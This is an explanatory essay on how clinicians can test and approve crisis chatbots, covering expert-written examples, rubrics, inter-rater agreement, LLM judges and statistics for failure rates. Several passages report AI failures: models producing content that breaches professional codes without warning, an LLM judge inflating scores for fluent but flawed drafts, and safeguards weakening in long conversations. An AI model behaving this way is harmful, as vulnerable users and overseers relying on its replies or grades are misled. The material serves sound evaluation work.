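*TenetBench* measures how models respond when a request conflicts with a written professional rule. Anichkov and colleagues used Russian-language codes for fifteen professions to generate 3,433 requests, each conflicting with a particular clause. The requests look like ordinary office work. For example, a school psychologist might ask for a letter to parents summarizing an assessment, but the letter as requested would breach the psychologist's code. Of 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode, 11 produced text that conflicted with the code for most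 of the requests, usually without a warning. The weaker models obeyed prohibitions twice as often as they fulfilled obligations. If that pattern also holds for crisis behavior, a model could reliably avoid describing methods and still often fail to offer the helpline.

These results give a hospital good reason not to assume that a chatbot will follow the hospital's professional rules just because the rules are written down and the chatbot sounds professional. They do not show that the models broke their developers' specifications, because nobody had trained the models on the fifteen codes.

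### Writing worked examples

A worked example is a concrete case with a response and the reasons for judging it good or bad. If a psychiatrist writes the ideal response, the example is part of the specification, but if the model wrote the response, the example is evidence about the model's behavior. A company can easily mix the two in one presentation, so an expert should ask whether a person or the model wrote each response.

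Borderline cases make the most useful examples. For example, a man might spend an hour improving his résumé with the chatbot and then ask how to transfer ownership of his dog to his sister, "so nobody has trouble later". A psychiatrist might write a reply that briefly explains the transfer, asks what prompted it, and asks directly whether he is thinking of ending his life. In her notes, she would explain that giving away a pet can be a preparation for suicide, that he has shown no other sign of risk, and that a hotline number alone would seem bizarre to someone who is moving abroad. She would also record which facts would change her verdict, noting that the chatbot should just answer the question if he had mentioned a job in Singapore, but give the full crisis reply if he had said earlier that he couldn't go on.

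In *TenetBench*, every request that conflicts with a clause has a benign twin, which has the same setting, people and constraints and differs only in whether the request is legitimate. Without the twins, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A crisis test also needs benign twins, to catch a chatbot that offers everybody the 988 crisis line.

The *TenetBench* judge also records separately whether an answer does what the user asked, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. A warning never excuses a conflict. This mattered because nearly three-quarters of the warnings came with conflicting content. A reply that gave both the 988 number and a lethal dose would fail under the same rule.

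Anichkov and colleagues fixed the judge before collecting any human verdicts, so they could not tune it to match those verdicts. Specialists then labeled 1,860 items. The judge's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was between 0.89 and 0.93 for the three observations, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, 91% of the judge's "violation" verdicts changed to "no violation". The judge was therefore mostly applying the clause it was given rather than a general sense of what is unsafe.

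Examples from experts can be hard to collect. Szymanski and colleagues studied the university team building a chatbot for teachers and describe several attempts. The team first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up because recording could discourage clients and damage their trust. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little material and needed too much cleaning. The developers then built a simulated teacher that asked questions in a chat window, and 18 experts wrote more than 130 dialogues with it. These were still too few for training, so the team generated synthetic dialogues modeled on them to reach 1,000. It did not evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly.

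A team working on suicidal crises would face the same problems, with even stronger reasons not to record real conversations. An approver who hears that a model learned from "expert examples" should ask how many of them an expert wrote and how the experts chose their cases. One of the teaching experts could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the prompts became repetitive, and looked for the more interesting ones to stay engaged. Choosing cases this way can leave the dull, common ones underrepresented.

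### Cases as precedents

The same experts found it harder to write general criteria than to write dialogues. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria for an LLM judge. The developers had drafted these from online guidance and thought them too generic. During the workshops, the experts kept slipping into judging the chatbot instead of the criteria, and one told Szymanski and colleagues that it had been hard to keep track of which one they were assessing. The experts noticed replies where they disagreed with the judge's score, but they made only small edits because they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores. They asked for the criteria in advance and for a way to test their changes live.

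This evidence comes from one small team at one university, working on teaching rather than medicine. The difficulty still seems likely to be common, because clinicians decide cases every day but rarely write rules for a machine to apply. An obvious response is to start with cases and derive the clauses from them.

In common-law systems, a statute may require "reasonable care", and lawyers learn what that means from decided cases. A panel of clinicians could define "signs of danger" in the same way. Suppose a user writes, "I won't be a problem for anyone much longer." Each panel member first decides alone whether the message shows signs of danger. The panel then discusses it and records its decision, the facts that mattered and any dissent. Reviewers who later see a similar message compare its facts with the recorded case instead of debating the clause again. If the panel changes its decision,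 it records the date and the reason, and reviewers rescore the older transcripts that relied on the previous one.

Precedents are needed partly because careful readers disagree about how a rule applies. Anichkov and colleagues describe AIReg-Bench, for which people with legal training labeled text excerpts against single articles of a regulation. Its creators considered the agreement between these annotators too low to support a strong conclusion. OpenAI's clinicians also often disagreed about which responses were desirable. A record of decided cases shows an approver where readers disagree and which side the company took, though it won't remove the disagreement.

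Only difficult cases are worth recording. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the updated Model Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when a decision is hard. An example in which someone announces a plan to die tonight and the chatbot offers 988 has the same fault. Even if all six clauses of the specification above came with examples like that, a psychiatrist would still not know how the chatbot would respond to the man with the dog.

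A precedent binds a model less than it binds a court. A judge has to read the earlier decisions and explain any departure from them. Decided cases affect a model's behavior only if the developers put them into its training or instructions, and even then the model only tends to follow them. Cases used for training lose much of their value as tests, so the panel should withhold some of its decided cases from the developers.

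### What people infer from a few examples

After reading a dozen good transcripts, an expert will form an opinion about conversations she has not seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of such inferences the human generalization function. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models.

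For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the researchers could partly predict the changes from the text. People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also sometimes generalized between questions that looked alike to them but on which the model performed differently. For example, Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked the positions of soccer players who swapped places and then failed on an almost identical question.

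Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of the participants' beliefs to compare eight language models. For each question, *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that the answer will be correct. The score is *b* if the answer is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where *α* is the weight on wrong answers. Relying on a model only when at least 99% confident corresponds to an *α* of 99. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but worst at the 99% threshold, because its many successes made people too confident about the questions it would get wrong. Scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, after rescaling to a maximum of 1, so the safest conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not help in the high-stakes setting.

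A more capable model can do worse in use than a weaker one if people trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People will correctly use the first for arithmetic, but they may trust the second with all of mathematics. Similarly, a clinic that uses a simple phrase list knows that the list will miss veiled messages and may keep a nurse on duty. It might send the nurse home after seeing a learned chatbot handle several veiled messages well.

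A model that succeeds on a hard case may still fail on an easier one. Experts may be tempted to assume otherwise because the inference is usually reasonable for people. A psychiatrist who can recognize suicidal intent in a remark about a dog will not miss "I am going to kill myself." *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

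In another of their experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result of each one. The best policy was to use the AI only for the problems that people found hard. Even with this practice, 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box". With only 117 participants the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that giving experts plain transcripts, without the chatbot's name, avatar or typing effect, would be an easy precaution.

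The same habit can make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. Of the parents who saw mistakes a person might make, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw equally useless but strange mistakes. A clinician who sees a crisis chatbot make one absurd error may reject it even if it misses fewer emergencies than a system whose errors look sensible.

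Human difficulty still helps predict where models make errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. Nearly all of the models made more errors as the problems got harder for people. But they still made errors at almost every level of difficulty, however low. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard problems. An expert can therefore expect models to do better on easier cases on average, but she can't conclude that the easy cases are safe.

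All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones no longer make many of these particular mistakes. But models can fail in a similar way in a crisis. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, whereas a human counselor would find a late message easier to interpret than an early one, because by then the danger is obvious.

In a later experiment, reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than those of generative AI. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that human-like answers can lead researchers to expect a model to generalize as people do, and that a model may do well on a scenario because the scenario was in its training data. A psychiatrist who tests a chatbot with a famous textbook vignette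 could get an excellent answer that is weak evidence of how well it would handle her own patients.

An expert should see several replies to each case, including the worst, because the same model can respond differently to the same message. *Beyond accuracy* reports that several of twelve models, each run three times on an educational assessment task, were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies that some people expect a chatbot to work like a decision tree. Someone with that expectation will think one correct reply is enough.

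### Hand-picked, random and difficult samples

How much an expert can learn from examples depends on who chose them and how. A company's hand-picked transcripts can illustrate what a clause means, and they show that the model can give a good reply, but not how often it does. If the company presents ten excellent conversations, the expert should ask how many it looked through to find them.

A random sample of real conversations shows what usually happens, but it contains very few crises. OpenAI estimates that only one or two in every 1,000 weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company could instead sample conversations that its classifier has flagged, which would give the expert plenty to read. But she would not see the people the classifier missed, and the chatbot may have failed those same people.

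Difficult cases are the best way to find weaknesses. Clinicians can write them to test a particular clause, using veiled language, long conversations, or a request for fiction that gradually turns personal. These cases don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, which may be much lower. The sample should also include plain cases, such as an explicit statement of intent after a hundred messages about homework, because a model that handles difficult cases can still fail on easy ones.

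An expert can reasonably ask for all of these, as long as the company labels each group and does not combine them into one score. She should also choose some cases herself after the developers have finished.

### Predicting the next reply

The experiments above suggest that an expert can't rely on her feeling that she understands a model after reading many examples. She can test her understanding by predicting what the model will do in cases she has not seen, much as the participants in those experiments did.

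A tester independent of the developers runs the model on new cases and hides the replies. The expert reads each case up to the point where the model must respond and writes down the probability that the reply will satisfy the specification. She then sees the replies. A colleague who does not know her predictions judges whether each reply passes, so that she isn't grading her own forecast.

The simplest score is the Brier score, which meteorologists use for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. If the expert gives a reply a 90% chance of passing, the squared difference is 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails.

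The tester should select cases so that about half are failures, and tell the expert this in advance. If the model passes nine cases in ten, an expert who writes 100% every time scores 0.10, which looks good although she has predicted none of the failures. When half the cases are failures, always writing 100% scores 0.50, and always writing 50% scores 0.25. If she gives 80% to the replies that pass and 30% to those that fail, she scores 0.065, which shows she can tell the two groups apart. If the model fails 1% of the time, the tester will need about 2,000 conversations to collect 20 failures.

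Her largest errors are more informative than her score. If she was confident that the model would catch a plain statement of intent and it didn't, she has probably been assuming that cases easy for her are also easy for the model. If most of her errors are in long conversations, she can ask for more tests of long conversations or exclude them from the approval. If another expert with the same training does just as badly, the model may be hard to predict in those cases, and more study of the transcripts won't help.

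A good score shows that the expert knows where the model fails, but she still has to decide whether those failures are acceptable. The score applies only to the version she studied and to cases like the ones in the check. After an update, the tester can run the old cases again and compare the new replies with her predictions. If many of her confident predictions are now wrong, she no longer knows the model well enough to rely on her earlier approval.

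## Test suites written and graded by experts

An expert who can predict many of a model's replies still doesn't know how often it fails on the dangers she cares about. Measuring that takes a test suite, and clinicians can contribute to almost every step of building one. VERA-MH, an open-source suite for suicide risk, is a good example because its developers have described most of the steps. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the suite's automatic scores with ratings by clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed it.

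### Choosing hazards and writing conversations

The developers first choose which hazards to test. VERA-MH began with suicide risk alone. It scores whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human help, stays supportive, and keeps within the limits of what an AI should do. A psychiatrist can approve such a list without help, and should mainly look for what it leaves out. For example, a perfect score on VERA-MH would not show that a chatbot responds safely to symptoms of a heart attack.

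To create conversations for the suite, clinicians wrote ten profiles of imaginary users, who differed in their symptoms, how much danger they were in and how openly they would talk about it. Language models then played these users in 90 conversations with three chatbots.

Clinicians who read the conversations found the users' problems mostly realistic but their writing style only somewhat realistic. The level of danger they saw matched the profile in 72% of ratings, but the level of openness matched in only 37%. The mismatch in openness is a problem because chatbots have the most trouble recognizing veiled remarks, and the suite's description may not show how many it actually contains. An expert should check this by reading the conversations before anyone scores the chatbot.

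### Writing the rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for scoring a response. The VERA-MH rubric has 30 items, such as failing to ask about safety when there are signs of risk. Raters use them to rate the chatbot's behavior in each of the five areas as best practice, suboptimal, or having high potential for harm. The most severe item determines the rating, so good behavior elsewhere cannot make up for it.

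HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers health conversations in general. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

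Suppose the rubric for the tight chest and aching jaw gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining that the heart could be the cause, 5 for plain language and 4 for asking about breathlessness. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. That score may fairly measure the reply's general quality, but a user who relies on it could die. A physician can approve every criterion and its weight and still get a misleading total, so she should ask for the essential criteria to be scored separately as pass or fail.

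The choice of cases and criteria affects the total even more. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59.8% on the full HealthBench, 31.6% on a selection of hard conversations, and 92.8% on a version that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians.

An average can also hide variation between attempts. If a tester sends the same message ten times, a model that scores 81% every time has the same average as one that scores 90% nine times and zero once. But a person in a crisis gets only one reply, and from the second model it could be the one that scored zero. For safety, the lowest of several scores on each case is therefore more informative than the average. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), two models answered a set of clinical questions five times each. The five answers received the same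 safety label only 68% of the time.

A report of such a score has to include the number of attempts, because the score falls as attempts increase. A model that replies safely 98% of the time will give ten safe replies in a row only about 82% of the time.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests the help a model gives to clinicians. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that clinicians tested 6,924 conversations before the related product's release and that physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. About 28 responses did not get that rating, and an approver should ask to read them. Clinicians can catch some mistakes that a frightened member of the public would act on, so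 this result is weak evidence about the crisis chatbot.

### Scoring, ties and pass marks

Three clinicians independently rated each VERA-MH conversation without knowing which chatbot produced it. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. The researchers used the majority view for the 113 where two agreed and the psychologist's view for the one three-way split.

Majority rule is simple, but the approver should look at what the outvoted clinicians thought. The most common disagreement was between ratings of "best practice" and "high potential for harm". If one clinician in three sees serious danger in a reply, it may still be unsafe even though the majority approved it, so the panel would do better to discuss the case and record its decision as a precedent.

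The passing standard can also require that a dangerous error fail the model even if its total score is high. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal errors". A psychiatrist could set the same kind of rule for the chatbot, with a minimum score for overall quality and a list of errors that each mean failure.

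Knowing how well people do on the same test also helps an expert judge the pass mark. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from a recent model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above the physicians' replies and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals. If careful physicians fail 5% of a suite's cases, a pass mark of 99% may be unrealistic, or the rubric may be wrong.

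### OpenAI's mental-health evaluation

OpenAI followed these steps in its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. It mapped the potential harms, began to measure them, had outside experts review its definitions and policies, then retrained the model and measured again. It used its taxonomies, the written guides to such conversations, both to teach the model and to track its performance. About 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 helped with the work.

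Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. In a separate, automated evaluation, compliance rose from 77% to 91%.

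Both results point to a real improvement, but an approver would need more detail. OpenAI did not publish the rates, so a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. The automated comparison was with the August version of GPT-5, so the two results do not measure the same change.

It is also unclear what "compliance" requires. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that a reply contains nothing the company's policies disallow. Mental health scores on this measure rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, nearly matching the 27% and 92% that the announcement calls compliance. The suicide figures cannot be matched this way because the addendum splits self-harm into two categories. A psychiatrist should ask whether a harmless reply that never offers a helpline would pass.

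Later scores have gone down as well as up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives self-harm scores of 92.6% for GPT-5.1, 98.7% for GPT-5.4, 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this variation may be chance, but a clinic with a pass mark of 95% would have accepted GPT-5.4 and rejected GPT-5.5. The card warns against comparing these figures with earlier published ones because the policies, graders and cases change, so the 94.5% doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than the model that scored 91% in October 2025.

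### How much agreement is good agreement

Whether the 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two raters who accept nearly every reply will usually agree even if neither reads them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

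Suppose two psychiatrists judge the same 100 replies and agree on 74. If each accepts half the replies, they would agree by chance 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 for accepting plus the same for rejecting), so kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. If each accepts 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

| | Each accepts 50 of 100 | Each accepts 80 of 100 |
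|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 37 | 67 |
| Both reject | 37 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The second column should worry an approver because the two psychiatrists agree about which replies are fine but mostly disagree about which are dangerous. Of the 33 replies that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only seven.

Raters can agree often even when their chance-corrected agreement is low. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on harmful counseling with those of two experts. Agreement was 78 to 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The VERA-MH clinicians agreed in 83% of pairwise comparisons, a similar rate, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 because they spread their ratings over four categories and would rarely have matched by chance. OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair"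 and did not publish a kappa. An expert should ask for the full table of each rater's accept and reject decisions, since kappa can also be low simply because failures are rare.

### Why experts disagree and what a pass then means

Some disagreement comes from the test itself. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. The odds of a split more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, though this too explained only a small part of the disagreement. A test writer can at least supply missing facts that a real chatbot would have.

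Other disagreements are about what good care is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies on eight five-point scales. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, their reliability was still only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed more about suicide than about attention disorders. In interviews, one said avoiding harm came first, another worried that a cold but safe reply would drive the person away, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

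The worst scale was the one for boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Their scores average about 3, which reflects neither opinion. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve such differences. However, the panel could replace the scale with two yes-or-no questions, asking whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether a reply needs to say it comes from an AI, but that question belongs in the specification, where an approver can see it and decide.

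VERA-MH's history suggests that narrower questions help raters agree. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which clinicians agreed on only 36 to 48% of ratings, depending on the area. *VERA-MH* (2026) partly attributes the later improvement to narrower questions asked in a fixed order. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found that scores on narrow, case-specific items were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. But the later VERA-MH raters were also trained, got feedback after each batch and worked for the same employer. Their agreement shows that they apply the rubric consistently, but psychiatrists elsewhere might still object to its criteria.

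Whether a reply passes therefore depends on how the experts' verdicts are combined. In the second column of the table, the same 100 replies score 67% if both psychiatrists must accept, 80% if either one grades alone, and 93% if one acceptance is enough. For errors that could kill someone, it makes sense to count a reply as failed if any expert rejects it, at least until the panel has discussed it. A majority vote is enough for questions of tone.

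The approver should also know which side of a dispute the model takes. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, including whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Most of the 12 language models nearly always gave the same answer when asked ten times, even where the physicians were sharply divided. A patient who sees several doctors may hear several defensible views, but a chatbot will probably give everyone the same one. A panel that approves the chatbot's answer on a disputed point is therefore choosing that view for all the chatbot's users.

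### Can a language model do the grading?

Clinicians can't regrade thousands of conversations after every update, so developers use an LLM judge. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, which grades each criterion in a separate request and agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other (55 to 75% of the time). An expert can check the judge without knowing how it works by asking for its sensitivity and specificity, as she would for a diagnostic test. Here an unsafe reply is the disease, and a panel's verdicts are the reference standard.

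A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss dangerous replies. VERA-MH's main judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, slightly better than the clinicians had with one another. But the four judges Bentley and colleagues tried caught only 77 to 85% of the "high potential for harm" ratings, and missing dangerous replies makes a chatbot look safer than it is.

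In Afrasyab's July 2026 study, the model used as a judge flagged many safe answers as unsafe. Four models answered clinical questions, many with important information missing, and an answer counted as unsafe if it was more confident than the information given to the model justified. Three physicians reviewed a sample of the answers. The judge, a small OpenAI model, flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. Six answers are too few to establish that the judge rarely misses unsafe ones.

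Such a judge can work as a filter, because clinicians need to read only the conversations it flags. But the failure rate it gives for the chatbot is useless without correction. If a chatbot failed in 2% of conversations, a judge that caught every failure but wrongly flagged 45% of the rest would give a failure rate of about 46%.

Afrasyab also had a second judge, from Anthropic, score the same answers. The two judges agreed 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. The first rated 1,147 answers unsafe that the second rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. When two of the physicians reviewed 46 of these disputed answers, they agreed with the second judge every time. The prompt Afrasyab was testing, which made the models more cautious, reduced unsafe answers by 25 percentage points according to the first judge and by 13 according to the second. Both judges detected the improvement, but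 a company could pass or fail a fixed mark depending on which judge it used.

The Polish exam study is a more extreme case. Karp and colleagues had three language models write the judgment that candidates for the appeal chamber must write. The official examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber, graded the drafts by its usual standards. GPT-4o also graded them after being given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

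| Author of the draft | Committee's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee would have disqualified all three drafts for fundamental errors, while GPT-4o scored them far above the 50-point mark. The biggest gap was in the use of legal provisions, worth up to 30 points, where the committee gave every draft 0 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. Their scores for language and style were much closer. Some drafts were so fluent that the committee thought they were sound until it read them closely.

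This was one older judge grading three drafts. Current models are far more capable, but they could still make the same mistake with a crisis reply that is warm and well written yet never asks whether the person is in danger. HealthBench asks the judge about one specific criterion at a time, which should reduce the risk because style is less likely to affect the answer to "Does the reply give a crisis number?" than the score for a 30-point category. The panel still has to compare the judge's verdicts with its own on a sample that includes many well-written replies that fail, and repeat the check whenever the judge, the rubric or the chatbot changes.

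### Who writes the test and who scores it

OpenAI wrote its taxonomies, trained the model on them, chose the difficult cases and built the automated graders. This arrangement can exaggerate progress even if everyone involved is honest. According to the addendum, OpenAI built its tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If a test consists of 100 conversations chosen because the old model failed on them, the old model scores zero, and a new model that is no better overall will probably beat it just by failing on different conversations. This effect could account for some of the rise from 77% to 91%. An outside author who chose the cases without seeing either model's replies would avoid it.

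Outsiders also test for different things. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had clinicians write the scoring guide and 43 volunteer therapists and trainees help assess an openly available model. They point out that a chatbot can do harm by withdrawing from the conversation when someone mentions suicide, because the person may feel dismissed or abandoned. A test only for disallowed content could pass such a reply.

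Publishing a rubric lets people outside the company use it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. But developers can also train on a public test, which is another reason to withhold some cases.

The judge should be independent as well. Language models may favor their own writing, so *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used only judges that had not written any of the answers. Bentley and colleagues likewise advise against having a model grade its own answers or those of another model from the same family.

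A chatbot company could set up its test like the IDx-DR trial, in which the developer froze the system and an outside firm held the results. An outside panel would write the final cases after the freeze, and clinicians who don't work for the company would grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If three clinicians each spent 15 minutes on each of 200 conversations, the grading would take 150 hours in total, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford.

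## How much a run of passed tests proves

Suppose the chatbot passes all 200 of those conversations. A chatbot that fails in one crisis out of every 100 would still pass all 200 about 13% of the time. An approver needs to know how high the true failure rate could be when the tests have found no failures.

### The rule of three

If the chatbot fails a proportion *p* of crises, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect run is therefore less likely at higher failure rates. Statisticians conventionally use the 95% upper limit, which is the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time.

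The upper limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and applies it to samples of more than 30.

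A single failure raises the limit. The calculation then uses the probability of seeing at most one failure, which changes the 3 to about 4.7. With two failures, it becomes 6.3.

| Number of tests | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% |

A company needs about 30,000 passes to support a claim that the chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crises, or about 47,000 tests if one of them fails. It must choose the number in advance, because stopping when the result looks good gives a misleadingly low limit on the failure rate. The company also can't fix the one failure and still count the other passes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the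 software.

### From a failure rate to people

The expected number of failures is the number of users, times the share in crisis, times the failure rate. If a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applies to them, 15,000 people a week are in crisis. After 1,000 perfect tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 45 failures a week, or about 2,300 a year. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be 78 failures a year.

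Not every failure leads to serious harm. If one in 100 did, the 2,300 failures would seriously harm 23 people a year. A clinician is better placed than an engineer to estimate that proportion, and she should record it separately from the failure rate because it is based on different evidence.

### When tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but many test suites contain several versions of each case. A tester might change the person's age, sex or wording but not the medical facts. If the chatbot recognizes the emergency in one version, it will probably recognize it in the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new case would.

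The usual correction is called the design effect. If there are *n* tests in total, *m* versions of each case, and a correlation *r* between the results for versions of the same case, the tests are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all versions of a case always pass or fail together. For example, one study of a chatbot's triage advice used 60 cases in 16 variants, or 960 tests. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 960 / (1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 113 independent tests. If all 960 passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 2.7% instead of 0.3%.

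More variants would hardly help, because at that correlation even an infinite number of variants of 60 cases is equivalent to only 120 independent tests. The company would have to write new cases. The approver can't estimate the correlation from a perfect run, because every result is the same. They can ask for an estimate from an earlier version that failed some tests, or cautiously count the suite as 60 tests.

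Variants of a request are still useful for finding failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Failures can also cluster for reasons unrelated to how the tester wrote the cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. They show that assuming test results are independent sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, an assessor should be less confident after a perfect run than after a run with a few failures. This is probably because a perfect run can mean that the tests tend to pass or fail together, while isolated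 failures suggest that they don't.

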